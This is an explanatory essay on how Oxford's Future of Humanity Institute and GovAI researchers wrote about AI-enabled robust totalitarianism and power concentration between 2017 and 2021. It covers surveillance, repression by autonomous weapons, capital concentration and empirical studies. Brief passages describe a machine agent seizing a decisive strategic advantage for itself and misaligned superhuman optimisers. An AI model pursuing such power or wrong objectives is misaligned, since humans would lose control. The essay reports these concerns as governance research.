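# Robust totalitarianism and power concentration in Oxford AI governance writing, 2017–2021

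## The Oxford groups, their texts and the terms they used

AI governance is the study of how societies can best handle the arrival of advanced artificial intelligence. It covers laws, institutions, agreements and incentives, while AI safety covers the engineering question of how to build systems that behave well. Much of the field's early writing came from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and a group inside it, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Between 2017 and 2021, researchers there named robust totalitarianism as one of the gravest dangers, meaning total political control that AI makes very hard to resist, overthrow or outlast. They also had a broader, related worry about power concentration, a shift of control over wealth, force or decisions to one person, group, firm or state.

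### The institute and the centre

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2005, initially for three years. According to its closing statement, FHI brought philosophers, computer scientists, mathematicians and economists together to study big questions about the future of civilisation. AI was not its main subject at the start. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg 2024), a history by one of the institute's researchers, traces the turn to AI to a book on existential risk that Bostrom began in 2009. The chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014), and AI safety became a major focus of the institute.

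Work on governance followed a few years later. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who had worked on the causes of war and peace, started a research group on the global politics of AI at Yale in 2016. He joined FHI in 2017 to set up the Governance of AI Program, and in 2018 founded the Centre that succeeded it. GovAI's website gives these dates. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) dates the founding to ten years earlier, which is correct only if one counts from the Yale group.

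The group was small. Dafoe spoke of almost a dozen people in a podcast interview (Wiblin and Harris, 2018, *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world for the possibility that...*), and GovAI had nine core researchers and 21 affiliates and collaborators, according to its *Annual Report 2020*. Sandberg recounts that the group still grew into the largest team at FHI, which had around 40 staff at its peak just before the pandemic.

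GovAI left the university in 2021 and became an independent nonprofit. Sandberg writes that the group wanted to escape bureaucratic restrictions imposed by the Faculty of Philosophy, FHI's home within Oxford. GovAI's announcement at the time, *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*, states that the AI company DeepMind had offered Dafoe a senior role, and that the centre could remain a university body only if he held both posts, which Oxford would not allow. The two accounts are compatible, since the announcement also mentions that the group had already considered becoming a nonprofit, partly to reduce administrative overhead. The job offer therefore probably settled the timing of a move that already looked attractive. Ben Garfinkel, a member since the group was at Yale, became acting director and still leads the organisation.

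The faculty froze FHI's fundraising and hiring from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024. Its decline may have limited how much research followed the texts below.

### Four texts and their readers

Four pieces of writing carry most of what the Oxford researchers published on the subject in these years:

- First version 2016, revised 2018, in print 2020. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, work out which properties a good policy would need if superintelligent machines were on their way.
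- Draft July 2017, version 1.0 on 27 August 2018. Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, sets out a research agenda for the new field and lists robust totalitarianism among four sources of catastrophic risk.
- 11 February 2019. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argue that accidents and misuse do not cover all the ways in which AI can do harm.
- September 2020. Dafoe (2020), in *AI Governance*, an essay subtitled *Opportunity and Theory of Impact*, explains what research in the field is for and how it might do some good.

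Dafoe wrote or co-wrote all four. "The Oxford view" of these years is therefore in large part the view of one political scientist and a few close colleagues, although the agenda credits dozens of people with comments and contributions, and Bostrom clearly influenced the group's vocabulary.

The policy paper was published in 2020, but its first version dates from 2016, before the Oxford program began. In the order they were written, the texts move away from superintelligence. The policy paper takes it as the premise, the agenda covers it along with much more modest technology, and the 2019 article does not rely on it. In the 2020 essay, Dafoe treats it as one of three useful perspectives and stresses the need to prepare for more conventional scenarios too.

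The intended readers also differed, which affects how much one can read into any single phrase. Dafoe's preface says the agenda focuses on extreme risks because it addresses scholars, policymakers and philanthropists who already prioritise extreme stakes. Many of them belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort. The preface adds that risks are often more urgent to anticipate than opportunities, and that markets are less likely to deal with them. It cautions that this focus does not necessarily mean extreme dangers are probable or the most important ones. Nor does the agenda offer strong advice on what to work on first, since Dafoe thought researchers should specialise according to skill and interest. The inclusion of robust totalitarianism in a list of four catastrophes is therefore evidence that Dafoe thought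 it possible and very bad, but not that he was predicting it or telling researchers to drop other work.

The policy paper was written for a wider audience. Under its earlier title, *Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence*, the paper by Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn describes its findings as relevant to states, AI firms, investors and non-governmental organisations. Remco Zwetsloot, then a doctoral student at Yale and an affiliate of the centre, wrote the 2019 article with Dafoe for *Lawfare*, which covers law and national security. They had the designers of national AI strategies in mind and wanted more social scientists and historians in the discussion. Dafoe's 2020 essay returns to a narrower audience, mainly longtermists, who hold that effects on the far future deserve great moral weight.

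### The vocabulary

Dafoe's agenda defines superintelligence as AI that is "vastly better than humans at all important tasks". Such a system would be as far ahead of the best surgeon at surgery and the best general at war as a pocket calculator is ahead of people at long division. Bostrom and colleagues add to the concept that superintelligence could bring about revolutionary economic and technological advances on timescales much shorter than today's. They assume it will arrive and reason from there, without arguing that it will. Dafoe's agenda cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median respondent gave roughly a 10% chance of AI better than all humans at all tasks within a decade, and 25% within two, though Dafoe warned that such forecasts are not especially reliable.

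Dafoe defined transformative AI as advanced AI that could lead to "radical changes in welfare, wealth, or power", a lower bar than superintelligence. His definition fell between those of other writers, some of whom kept the term for changes on the scale of the industrial revolution, while others applied it to the routine reorganisation of an industry. Software that could only recognise passers-by on street cameras would not be a superintelligence, but it would meet Dafoe's definition if it let a government follow all its opponents at once. The political danger could therefore arise before superhuman machines exist. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, Dafoe argued that the AI of that time could support universal surveillance with only more data, sensors and computing power.

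Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals intended by its principal, the person or body it works for. A satnav that sends a lorry down a farm track because the track is shorter follows its instruction but not the driver's purpose. Dafoe (2017), in a talk at an effective altruism conference in Boston, described the large-scale version of the problem, in which people build very powerful optimisers but specify the wrong objective, which the optimisers then pursue with great competence. The agenda uses the phrase "not fully aligned with human values", which sets a more demanding standard than matching the principal's intentions. The difference is harmless when the principal wants what humanity wants, but it is crucial when the principal is a dictator, because a system could do what he intends and still violate human values.

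Dafoe, using wording from the FHI philosopher Toby Ord, defines an existential risk as a risk of human extinction "or other destruction of humanity's long-term potential". The second half of the definition allows tyranny to count as an existential risk. On this view, humanity can lose its future even if everyone stays alive, much as a twenty-year-old can lose theirs by going to prison for life.

Dafoe's talk contains the basic calculation behind the Oxford researchers' concern with this category. If only a billion people live on Earth at any time, and humanity lasts a billion years, then with lives of about a century there will be 10,000 trillion lives, so even a minute reduction in the chance of losing them has a large expected value. Dafoe told the audience to use the figures as an aid to thinking and not to take them too seriously. The calculation counts lives, so it fits extinction better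 than oppression, since a totalitarian world that lasted as long might contain as many people. Ranking such a world alongside extinction requires a further judgement about how bad those lives would be, or how much better a free civilisation would have become, and people who agree on the arithmetic can disagree about that.

The remaining three terms concern how someone might come to control the world, and for how long. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate everyone else. Bostrom gave the idea a chapter in *Superintelligence*, and the Oxford texts apply it to different holders. Bostrom and colleagues write of empowering "some actor", which could be a government or a firm, and this would be a case of concentrated human power. Dafoe's 2020 essay describes a machine agent that gains the advantage for itself, in which case humans would lose control altogether.

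A singleton, a term Bostrom introduced in a 2005 essay, is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The term covers both a democratic world government and a global dictatorship.

Lock-in occurs when an arrangement, good or bad, becomes permanent or nearly so. Railway gauge is a mild case, since a country can choose any width of track before it lays the first line but can change it afterwards only at enormous expense. Dafoe worried about a permanent lock-in of bad values, which global robust totalitarianism was one way to bring about.

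A big lead does not automatically produce a single ruler, nor does a single ruler automatically produce a permanent regime. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not conquer the world, either because its lead was not decisive or because its leaders chose not to use it that way. A singleton could fall apart after a generation. Values can also lock in without any ruler, if competition between many states or firms keeps putting those that depart from them at a disadvantage.

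Political scientists usually call a government authoritarian if it monopolises political power and suppresses opposition but otherwise leaves a fair amount of life alone. A totalitarian government claims control over the whole of society, including work, worship, friendship and belief. Spain in Franco's later decades is a standard example of authoritarian rule, and the Soviet Union under Stalin is one of totalitarian rule. The boundary is blurred in practice, and Dafoe's agenda uses both terms. He writes of new tools of repression "empowering authoritarian governments" and also of democracies sliding back into totalitarianism. Evidence that AI helps an existing autocrat stay in office supports the claim about authoritarian governments, but it falls well short of showing that anyone could control a whole society indefinitely.

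### Why obedient machines do not settle the matter

An AI system aligned in the sense of doing exactly what its owner intends would not turn on its owner, but the owner could still intend harm. Rulers have always had to work through other people, who sometimes refuse. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, Dafoe pointed out that many authoritarian governments fell because the army would not fire on citizens, and that autonomous weapons with no human in the chain of command could take this protection away. A weapon perfectly aligned in this sense would carry out a tyrant's orders without misreading or refusing them.

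Building AI systems to refuse criminal orders, as designers perhaps should, raises questions about institutions and power more than about engineering. Such a system is no longer perfectly obedient, so somebody has to decide which orders it refuses and stop governments from ordering a version without that restriction. Sandberg gives much the same reason for FHI's move into governance, saying that a technical solution to AI safety might not be enough because getting people to develop and deploy AI safely was a separate set of problems.

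## How AI could make totalitarian rule robust

Dafoe's 2018 agenda lists four sources of catastrophic risk from advanced AI, starting with robust totalitarianism. The second is war between great powers, since AI might give a state a reason to attack before a rival grows too strong, or speed up a crisis until nobody can manage it. The third is superhuman systems that do not fully share human values. The fourth is value erosion, in which competitors keep giving up things they care about to stay competitive. Dafoe calls the first three risks acute, whereas value erosion could still happen in a world that avoided the other three.

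Dafoe treats all four risks as negative externalities, meaning harms that fall on people other than those who cause them, such as factory smoke. The label fits totalitarianism a little awkwardly, because a dictator who spies on opponents intends the harm, unlike a factory owner whose smoke harms the neighbours. It fits better for the firms and researchers who develop face recognition and suffer none of the harm when a government uses it against dissidents. Dafoe thought the right institutions could radically reduce all four risks, and perhaps eliminate them. That condition is hard to meet for totalitarianism, because the state, which normally deals with externalities, is the source of the danger.

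The two-sentence entry on totalitarianism lists the technologies that could make it robust: advanced lie detection, social manipulation, autonomous weapons, and ubiquitous sensors and digital footprints. It adds that power could shift from the public towards elites "and especially leaders", exposing democracies to "totalitarian backsliding, capture, and consolidation". The concern therefore includes democracies becoming totalitarian as well as existing dictatorships lasting. Dafoe works out the mechanisms in section 4.1, on forms of government, which fills a little over two of the agenda's fifty-odd pages.

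### Six factors that shape a government

Elections, open legislative debate and a free press depend on many conditions, and Dafoe thought AI would plausibly change some of them. He named six factors: the distribution of control over wealth, and technologies for surveillance, repression, persuasion, personal advice and collective action.

Dafoe gives three reasons why people concerned with extreme risks should care about domestic politics. Trends inside countries are evidence about which kind of regime will prevail in the long run. They shape the governments that matter most for AI, chiefly those of the United States and China. They also limit which global institutions are feasible. If the second reason is right, a partial slide towards autocracy in one leading country could do worldwide damage even if nobody came close to ruling the world. But he adds that these questions matter less if human-level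 AI arrives within about ten years.

Wealth gets the least attention of the six, with just two sentences referring readers to existing research on inequality and government. Elsewhere, the agenda says more about the economics, including that a larger share of income will go to owners of capital if machines take over more of the work, but it does not explain how that would change the form of government. Dafoe suggested a possible link four years later, in the opening chapter of *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance* (2022). He argues that ordinary people gained wealth and freedom after the industrial revolution, perhaps because machines made their labour more valuable and because national power came to depend on an educated, free and supportive citizenry. AI could reverse this if it mostly replaces workers and leaves rulers with less need of popular support. A government that terrorises its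 engineers today gets worse engineering, a constraint that would no longer apply if machines did the work.

Dafoe makes this argument under the heading of value erosion and does not connect it to totalitarianism. It arguably belongs there, because it explains why a ruler could use the other mechanisms to control people without losing too much by doing so.

### How surveillance moves power

People unintentionally reveal information all day through search queries, emails, the identifiers that phones broadcast to nearby networks, and their faces on camera. Dafoe thought it plausible that this information would soon reveal a person's behaviour, intentions, psychology and social connections. Secret police have needed many people to analyse information as well as collect it. East Germany's Stasi employed around 90,000 people full-time, and a larger number of informants, to watch a country of about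 16 million. Software that can read, match and summarise the material removes much of that labour cost.

Power then shifts towards whoever can use the information. Dafoe infers that this will plausibly reinforce government authority, "and thus authoritarian systems". The step from authority to authoritarianism needs more argument, because a democratic government that gets better at catching tax evaders gains authority without becoming authoritarian. Whether it goes further depends on courts, elections and the press. Private firms also hold most search histories and emails, so a company may be the first to benefit when analysis becomes easier, and the state gains only if it can buy, demand or steal the data. Dafoe allows for some of this, noting that intense surveillance could also help countries verify agreements about AI, and that engineers might be able to design it to support liberal institutions.

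In the 2022 chapter, Dafoe extends the argument from citizens to officials. He writes that central control depends on how well an authority can monitor its agents and communicate with them. Ambassadors and ship captains used to make large decisions alone because instructions took weeks to arrive, and the telegraph and radio ended most of that freedom. AI could do the same to provincial governors and police chiefs. But he also gives examples of information technology that weakened central control, including the printing press and modern encryption, and concludes that it is too early to know whether AI will strengthen or weaken the state. This view is more cautious than the agenda's, although he also predicts that where citizens and authorities are in an uneasy balance, AI is likely to tip it towards the state.

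### Repression without willing officers

In a single paragraph of the agenda on persuasion and repression, Dafoe suggests that a state could use profiles of individuals, maps of social networks and cheap, effective persuasion to find and disrupt groups that work against it. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, he pointed to advertising, where much research money goes into learning how to make a particular person buy something or feel differently about it. The same methods could serve a political aim. When Wiblin remarked that a major state would need only the willingness to build such a system, Dafoe added that a public with any power would also have to fail to defend itself.

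If all this fails and a crowd gathers anyway, autonomous weapons matter because they cannot refuse to fire, as soldiers sometimes have. The following example is invented, and its numbers are only illustrative. Suppose a ruler needs ten commanders to carry out an order to shoot, and each independently refuses with probability 0.1. The chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If machines that always obey replace eight of the commanders, and the remaining two are no more loyal than before, that chance falls to 1 − 0.9², or 19%.

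Officers watch each other, and refusing is much safer for someone who expects colleagues to refuse too. The original example leaves this out by assuming that they decide independently. With ten independent commanders, the chance that five or more refuse is only about 0.16%, so nearly every refusal comes from a few officers whom the ruler can arrest and replace. In the extreme case where all ten always decide alike, there is a 10% chance that the ruler loses the whole army. This is closer to what happened in Romania in December 1989, when the army changed sides and the regime fell within days. If machines replace eight of the ten units, the chance of a joint refusal is still 10%, but the ruler keeps most of the force even if both remaining commanders refuse. The most important effect of automation may therefore be to make mass defection impossible, which the drop from 65% to 19% does not reflect.

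A ruler who needs only two commanders can also choose the two most loyal. If each would refuse with probability 0.02, the chance that at least one refuses falls to about 4%. But armed machines need programmers, mechanics and people who hold the authorisation codes, any of whom could refuse or sabotage an order. The example leaves these people out, and nobody yet knows how many of them a robotic police force would need.

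### What could push the other way

Dafoe thought AI could also help citizens, since personal AI advisors could let them take part in politics with better information and less effort. But he guessed that a useful advisor would need abilities close to general human-level intelligence, so it would probably arrive "relatively late in the sequence of transformative developments". Face recognition and cheap monitoring need much less advanced AI. If these tools of control come first, a regime may already be secure when the advisors appear, and can then decide which ones its citizens get.

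This guess has proved only partly right. Human beings still do most of the shooting when governments put down protests, but chatbots that can explain a tax bill or a party manifesto came into wide use within a few years, giving citizens some help earlier than Dafoe expected. However, the firms that run the chatbots, and the governments that license them, influence the advice they give.

Tools for collective action are the other main counterforce. Software could search social media for people who share a neglected political position and bring them together as a coalition. Dafoe's example is an American who would vote for a third party only if 40% of the other voters agreed to do the same. A lone third-party vote is usually wasted under the American system, so supporters withhold their votes even when there are many of them. Conditional pledges would solve this problem. They would also help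 protesters, since many people would join a march of 100,000 but not a march of fifty. However, the pledges would create a list of everyone willing to march, which the secret police would want. Whether such tools weaken a dictatorship depends on whether organisers can keep the pledges private until the threshold is met.

The entry on totalitarianism includes lie detection among its technologies, but section 4.1 also suggests that trusted lie detectors could reward sincerity in politics. Dafoe adds that they might instead reward self-delusion, because someone who believes a falsehood can pass the test.

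The agenda points to cryptography as a way to limit surveillance. Secure multiparty computation and homomorphic encryption allow a computer to analyse data without showing the analyst the unencrypted records. Police could learn that one traveller's purchases match those of a bomb-maker without seeing anything about anybody else. This protects people against idle snooping and leaks, but not against a government that misuses the searches, because the same system could look for the organisers of a strike. Somebody independent would have to approve the searches, so cryptography can add to legal safeguards but cannot replace them.

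In section 8, on institutions, Dafoe wanted governance institutions to withstand "drift and hijacking", and named totalitarian capture and the tyranny of the majority as the two extremes to avoid. He listed familiar constitutional safeguards: regular free elections, protected political expression, the rule of law with independent judges, a division of power, limits on the state, constitutional rights, and federalism. He urged AI researchers to learn from political scientists instead of reinventing good government. He also acknowledged that safety from dangerous technology might require concentrated authority.

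The agenda does not examine whether old defences such as constitutional safeguards would survive the new technologies. A court order to free a prisoner works because police officers and jailers carry it out, even against the government's wishes. If the guards are machines that obey only the executive, the judge cannot have the order enforced unless the executive agrees. Constitutional safeguards therefore depend partly on the same human consent that autonomous weapons would make unnecessary, and a constitution for an automated state would need to settle who can give the machines orders and who can countermand them.

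### Robust against what?

Dafoe never defines "robust", but he once applies the word in the agenda to the opposite kind of regime, when he asks how to build government that is "robust against sliding into totalitarianism". There it means able to withstand a particular threat. A totalitarian government faces several threats, and the mechanisms in section 4.1 help more against some than others.

The technologies in the agenda protect rulers against revolt better than against other threats. Surveillance helps a state find organisers before a movement grows, persuasion reduces the number of people willing to join, and autonomous weapons can be used against crowds that still form. If "robust" means only that the population cannot overthrow its rulers, the agenda gives a fairly complete account of how AI could make totalitarian rule robust.

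AI's effect on coups is harder to judge. The 2022 chapter draws on the strategist Edward Luttwak's 1968 book on coups, which calls information "the greatest asset" in an attempt to seize power. Dafoe adds that a plot's success often depends on when the incumbent finds out. Reliable lie detectors and constant monitoring of generals would therefore protect a ruler. Automated forces would make the regime safer from popular uprisings, but they could also make it easier for an insider to seize power. A conspirator who once had to win over ten commanders might need only two, or perhaps one engineer with access to the command system.

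Dictators grow old, and struggles to succeed them have often changed or ended regimes. Section 4.1 contains no mechanism by which AI could prevent this. Possible mechanisms include lie detectors that help a ruler choose a loyal heir, and AI systems that keep enforcing a dead ruler's instructions. The enforcement systems would have to be far more capable and reliable than the cameras and drones that make up most of the agenda's case.

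A regime also has to survive foreign enemies and economic competition. Surveillance helps only a little with these, and the argument about labour matters more. A stagnating economy and an expensive arms race contributed a good deal to the end of Soviet rule. If AI lets a repressive state be as productive as a free one, that weakness disappears. Alternatively, there might be no other states left to apply pressure. The 2022 chapter, citing a 2008 work by the economist Bryan Caplan, mentions global totalitarianism as a danger of trying to end rivalry between states by centralising power.

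This is in some tension with value erosion, the fourth risk on Dafoe's own list. That risk depends on competition putting anyone who sacrifices efficiency for something else at a disadvantage, and dictators sacrifice a lot of efficiency for control. A totalitarian state in a competitive world should therefore be under pressure to relax its control, unless AI lets it keep that control with almost no loss of efficiency or it has no competitors left.

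Robust totalitarianism belongs beside extinction only if a regime could survive coups, successions and rivals more or less indefinitely, as well as popular revolt. A regime that its citizens cannot overthrow might last sixty years, which would be terrible for the people living under it but would not destroy humanity's long-term potential. The agenda's mechanisms are strongest on preventing popular revolt, where the stakes are smaller. It offers least on succession, where a claim of permanence most needs support.

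### From a separate risk to one sentence

Dafoe's wording changed several times. The prepared part of his 2017 talk in Boston, which covered arms races, military uses, economic rivalry and governance, did not discuss totalitarianism. The theme appears in a milder form in the abstract of a lecture at Stanford on 25 January 2018. In *Governing the AI Revolution*, Dafoe (2018) listed "reinforced authoritarianism" among the challenges that existing or near-term capabilities could pose, alongside an oligopolistic world market and shifts in national power.

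Seven months later the agenda's abstract repeated that list almost exactly, but replaced authoritarianism with "reinforced totalitarianism". The body of the agenda called it "robust totalitarianism" and listed it first among the catastrophic risks. Changing authoritarianism to totalitarianism made the risk much more serious, for the reasons given in the previous section. Dafoe did not explain the change, and he cited no study for either the list entry or the paragraph on repression.

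By September 2020, robust totalitarianism no longer had its own category. Dafoe's essay of that month puts global robust totalitarianism under the heading "Inequality, Labor Displacement, Authoritarianism", as the extreme to which the other trends could lead. The Handbook chapter keeps a similar grouping, now called "Inequality, turbulence, and authoritarianism", and gives totalitarianism one sentence in it. That sentence names the same four technologies as in 2018 but says they could make totalitarianism "more robust", which treats robustness as a matter of degree rather than the mark of a distinct kind of regime.

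The wording alone does not show a loss of interest in totalitarianism. The cluster still comes first among the four in 2022, and its mechanisms return later in the chapter, where Dafoe discusses coups, weapons that bypass officers, and the balance between citizens and the state. Merging the topics also makes some sense, since unemployment and inequality may be how a democracy starts to decline. But the merger made totalitarianism harder to find for a researcher looking for a problem to work on. It had been at the top of the 2018 list under its own name, and by 2022 it was part of a paragraph about labour markets and polarisation.

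### Has AI surveillance made autocracies stronger?

When Dafoe wrote the agenda, there was almost no systematic evidence on this. In the most careful study since then, *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues matched records of local unrest in China with contracts under which police and other public security agencies bought facial-recognition AI. They found that agencies bought more of it in the quarter after unrest broke out. A simple comparison between places is therefore misleading, because the towns with the most unrest will tend to own the most AI, and the technology will seem not to reduce unrest, or even to increase it.

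To get round the problem, the economists used the weather. Certain conditions, mostly combinations of thunder, rain and visibility on days when people were already protesting elsewhere in China, make local unrest more likely. The same protest-prone weather produced less unrest in places where the police had already built up more AI. An increase of one standard deviation in the stock of police AI (a step from an average place to a fairly well-equipped one) weakened the effect of such weather by about a quarter. AI bought by other government departments made no such difference, which suggests that the use of AI in policing mattered, rather than general wealth or modernity. The estimate is not very precise. It is statistically significant at the usual 5% level in only two of the four versions that Beraja and colleagues report, and at the looser 10% level in the others.

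Beraja and colleagues also report a secondary result that bears on the argument about officers. Police departments hired fewer people in the year after they bought the technology, and assigned a larger share of recruits to desks instead of patrols. This is a shift in the direction Dafoe described, though far short of a robot army. Beraja and colleagues warn against concluding that China's political stability rests mainly on AI. They measured the number of local protests, which supports a modest claim about revolt but no claim about coups or successions.

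More recently, Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) express more doubt about the technology's power in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*. They point out that recorded dissent in China has kept rising as digital control has deepened, citing protests over unpaid wages, seized land and pollution, and the 2022 movement against covid lockdowns. This is consistent with the weather study because, as they acknowledge, protest can rise overall and still be lower than it would have been without the cameras. But it is evidence against the idea that China, the most heavily monitored large country in the world, has eliminated dissent.

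Chen and Zhan studied everyday obedience using two Chinese pilot surveillance projects that happened to coincide with national surveys. Under pervasive monitoring, people complied more with the authorities as they began to police themselves and each other. The effect faded as they got used to the cameras and learned how much they could do without being punished. If that pattern is general, a regime cannot rely on a surveillance system for decades without repeatedly renewing people's fear.

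In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) make the most ambitious sceptical argument, which is partly mathematical. They argue that any system for predicting who is dangerous has to set a threshold. A low threshold leads police to harass many innocent people, who grow angry, while a high one lets real opponents slip through. The problem is severe because active dissidents are rare. If one person in 10,000 is a genuine threat in a population of a million, a system that is right 99% of the time about both threats and non-threats will catch 99 of the 100 real opponents but also flag 9,999 innocent people, so about 99% of its alarms will be false. They also argue that citizens change their behaviour to avoid detection and that local officials falsify data to please their superiors. They conclude that a perfect police state is "mathematically out of reach".

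Perfect screening may be impossible, but a ruler could reduce false alarms by adding a second check. Suppose the state rechecks everyone flagged, using a test that is equally accurate but based on different information, so that its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. That would leave 98 real opponents and about 100 innocent people, a list short enough for the police to manage. Truly independent checks are hard to find, but AI makes extra rounds of screening cheaper. False alarms are also a problem for a ruler only to the extent that angry citizens can act against the regime. Anastasopoulos and Lian treat the harm that backlash does to a ruler as fixed, whereas the danger in Dafoe's scenario is that automated force would let a regime ignore backlash.

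Their own discussion of Iran illustrates the point. The government installed AI-driven cameras to enforce the headscarf law, but women kept defying it, and in January 2026 millions of people protested across all 31 provinces. The cameras neither prevented the uprising nor ended it. The regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000. AI surveillance failed, but the case is less reassuring about autonomous weapons. The outcome depended on whether the regime could find enough people willing to shoot, including some from abroad, and a ruler with reliable autonomous weapons would not need them.

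How long dictatorships last is closer to what "robust" ought to mean. According to an analysis by Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright, reported in Democracy Digest, the typical dictatorship ruled for about ten years between 1946 and 2000, and for nearly 25 years since. The researchers link the change to digital tools, which help regimes counter mass protest, now the main threat to them. The timing is consistent with this, but much else changed after the Cold War. Police forces also lacked good facial recognition for most of the period, so the figures are at best evidence about digital technology in general rather than AI in particular.

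The evidence is more worrying for countries that are neither firmly democratic nor firmly autocratic. Using data on the world trade in surveillance AI, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) found in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely than other countries to import the technology, and more likely to buy it from China. These countries are especially likely to buy Chinese systems after unrest at home, at about the same time as their institutions deteriorate. Writing in the Taipei Times (2024), the researchers described both the purchases and the deterioration as results of a government's pursuit of control, and declined to say that the technology causes the deterioration. They also reported suggestive evidence that countries that imported heavily during unrest were less likely than similar countries to become mature democracies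 later.

Carrozza and colleagues think AI helps governments moving toward autocracy more than established autocracies. China spent decades building neighbourhood committees, local police stations and networks of informers before it added surveillance software. A government without these institutions can now buy a working surveillance system as a package, and Carrozza and colleagues list Sri Lanka, the Philippines, Indonesia and Myanmar's military junta among the interested customers. A camera network is difficult to remove once it is connected to a national identity database, so a government that loses power may leave the system to its successor.

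## How superintelligence could concentrate wealth and power

Dafoe's agenda is mostly about existing governments that want more control. The policy paper by Bostrom and colleagues covers more ways that power could become too concentrated, including some that don't require a secret police. They imagine machines cheap and capable enough to replace almost all human labour, including research, and an economy that grows perhaps several orders of magnitude faster than today's.

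### Advice for people who disagree about politics

People have always disagreed about how to distribute wealth and power, so Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn use a "vector field" approach that doesn't require settling the argument. A vector field has an arrow at every point, like a wind map. In their paper, each point is a political outlook, and the arrow shows which way someone with that outlook should move if superintelligence were coming. They look for goals on which most of the arrows point the same way.

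In their notation, X is the emphasis someone gives to a goal today, Y is the set of special circumstances that superintelligence would bring, and f_Y(X) is the emphasis that person should give the goal in those circumstances. Their example is economic equality. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a social democrat rates the importance of equality at 7 out of 10 and a libertarian rates it at 2. If superintelligence made extreme inequality more likely, f might add 2 to each rating, giving 9 and 4. Both people would then put more emphasis on equality, but the gap between them would stay the same. If f multiplied the ratings instead, someone who started at zero would stay there. f could also change the goal itself, because some kinds of inequality may stop mattering in a very rich society while others matter more.

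The method fails if f has no pattern. Bostrom and colleagues concede that if every ideology needed its own answer, f would be "nothing more than a lookup table", and one would have to defend a single ethical standard or work through the rival ones in turn. Equality comes close to this case. Someone who objects to inequality only because of poverty could reasonably care less about it once everyone has plenty, while someone who objects to the rich dominating everyone else should care more. Splitting the goal in two can restore a pattern, since both people might accept that gaps in power will matter more than gaps in consumption. But somebody has to choose where to split it, which makes the method less neutral.

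*(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, took the lookup-table passage to mean only that facts matter separately from values. A commenter replied that the facts have to matter in a shared way, which is doubtful if one person thinks about material consumption and another about dignity and relationships. The commenter is right, and this is the method's most demanding assumption.

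Bostrom and colleagues also limit their desiderata to things that most actors would be glad to see everyone follow. Superintelligence might, for example, give A more reason to attack B and B more reason to attack A, but the desiderata don't include "attack each other more" because nobody would want that as a general policy. They therefore can't be used to predict what an actor with a good chance of winning will do.

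### Concentration and permutation

Bostrom and colleagues distinguish two ways a machine intelligence revolution could redistribute wealth and power. The first is concentration, in which income or influence becomes more unequal. At the extreme, one nation, organisation or individual owns and controls everything. The second is permutation, in which future wealth and influence become less correlated with present wealth and influence. At the extreme, the correlation is zero or even negative.

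Suppose four people hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 units of wealth. If they end up with 91, 4, 3 and 2, wealth has become far more concentrated but nobody has changed rank. If they end up with 10, 20, 30 and 40, the order has reversed but inequality is unchanged. If they end up with 2, 3, 4 and 91, wealth has become more concentrated and the order has reversed, so the person who started out poorest now owns nearly everything.

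Bostrom and colleagues call both outcomes "salient possibilities" but do not predict either. They claim only that extreme versions are more likely during a machine intelligence revolution than in ordinary times, which could be true even if the chance were small. They admit that they cannot fully justify this claim, and offer four dynamics as illustrations.

### Machines replace wages with profits

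Income from capital is much less evenly spread than wages. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth, according to *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025). For publicly traded shares it is over 0.9. If AI takes over human work, income that used to be paid as wages will go to whoever owns the machines.

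A hypothetical economy illustrates the size of the effect. A hundred people earn equal wages, and ten of them also own all the capital. If wages make up 60% of income, the ten owners receive 46% of the total, with 6% coming from wages and 40% from capital. If wages fall to 10% of income, the owners receive 91%. But if the economy has meanwhile grown tenfold, the other ninety people are two-thirds richer than before, even though their share of income has fallen from 54% to 9%.

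Thomas Piketty, whose data Bostrom and colleagues cite, argued that capital accumulation has long tended to widen inequality. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because capital has needed workers. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so when the rich bought more hammers, the return on hammers fell and wages rose. This would stop happening once robots could swing the hammers, so Trammell and Patel think Piketty is probably right about the future.

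How far AI concentrates income depends on how completely machines can replace people. In the model in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026), labour keeps a stable share of income if AI remains a tool that people use. If AI can do every essential task, almost all income eventually goes to the owners of scarce physical equipment, such as computing hardware and robots. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), labour's share falls once the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily AI can replace workers, exceeds one, but wages fall only above a higher threshold. In one of its calculations, 10% more AI raises wages by about 0.35% and lowers labour's share by about 1%. Rising wages would therefore be weak evidence against this kind of concentration.

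*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) reports mixed evidence so far on whether AI has displaced enough labour to show up in national totals. The argument still rests mainly on theory.

### One project gets there first

The paper's second possibility is that the first superintelligent system, or whoever controls it, gains a decisive strategic advantage. Capital could take decades to accumulate and would do so under existing laws, whereas a first mover with this advantage could rewrite them. Bostrom and colleagues add that the result depends on how the winner uses the advantage. A winner who gave most of it away would leave wealth and power less concentrated than the lead alone suggests.

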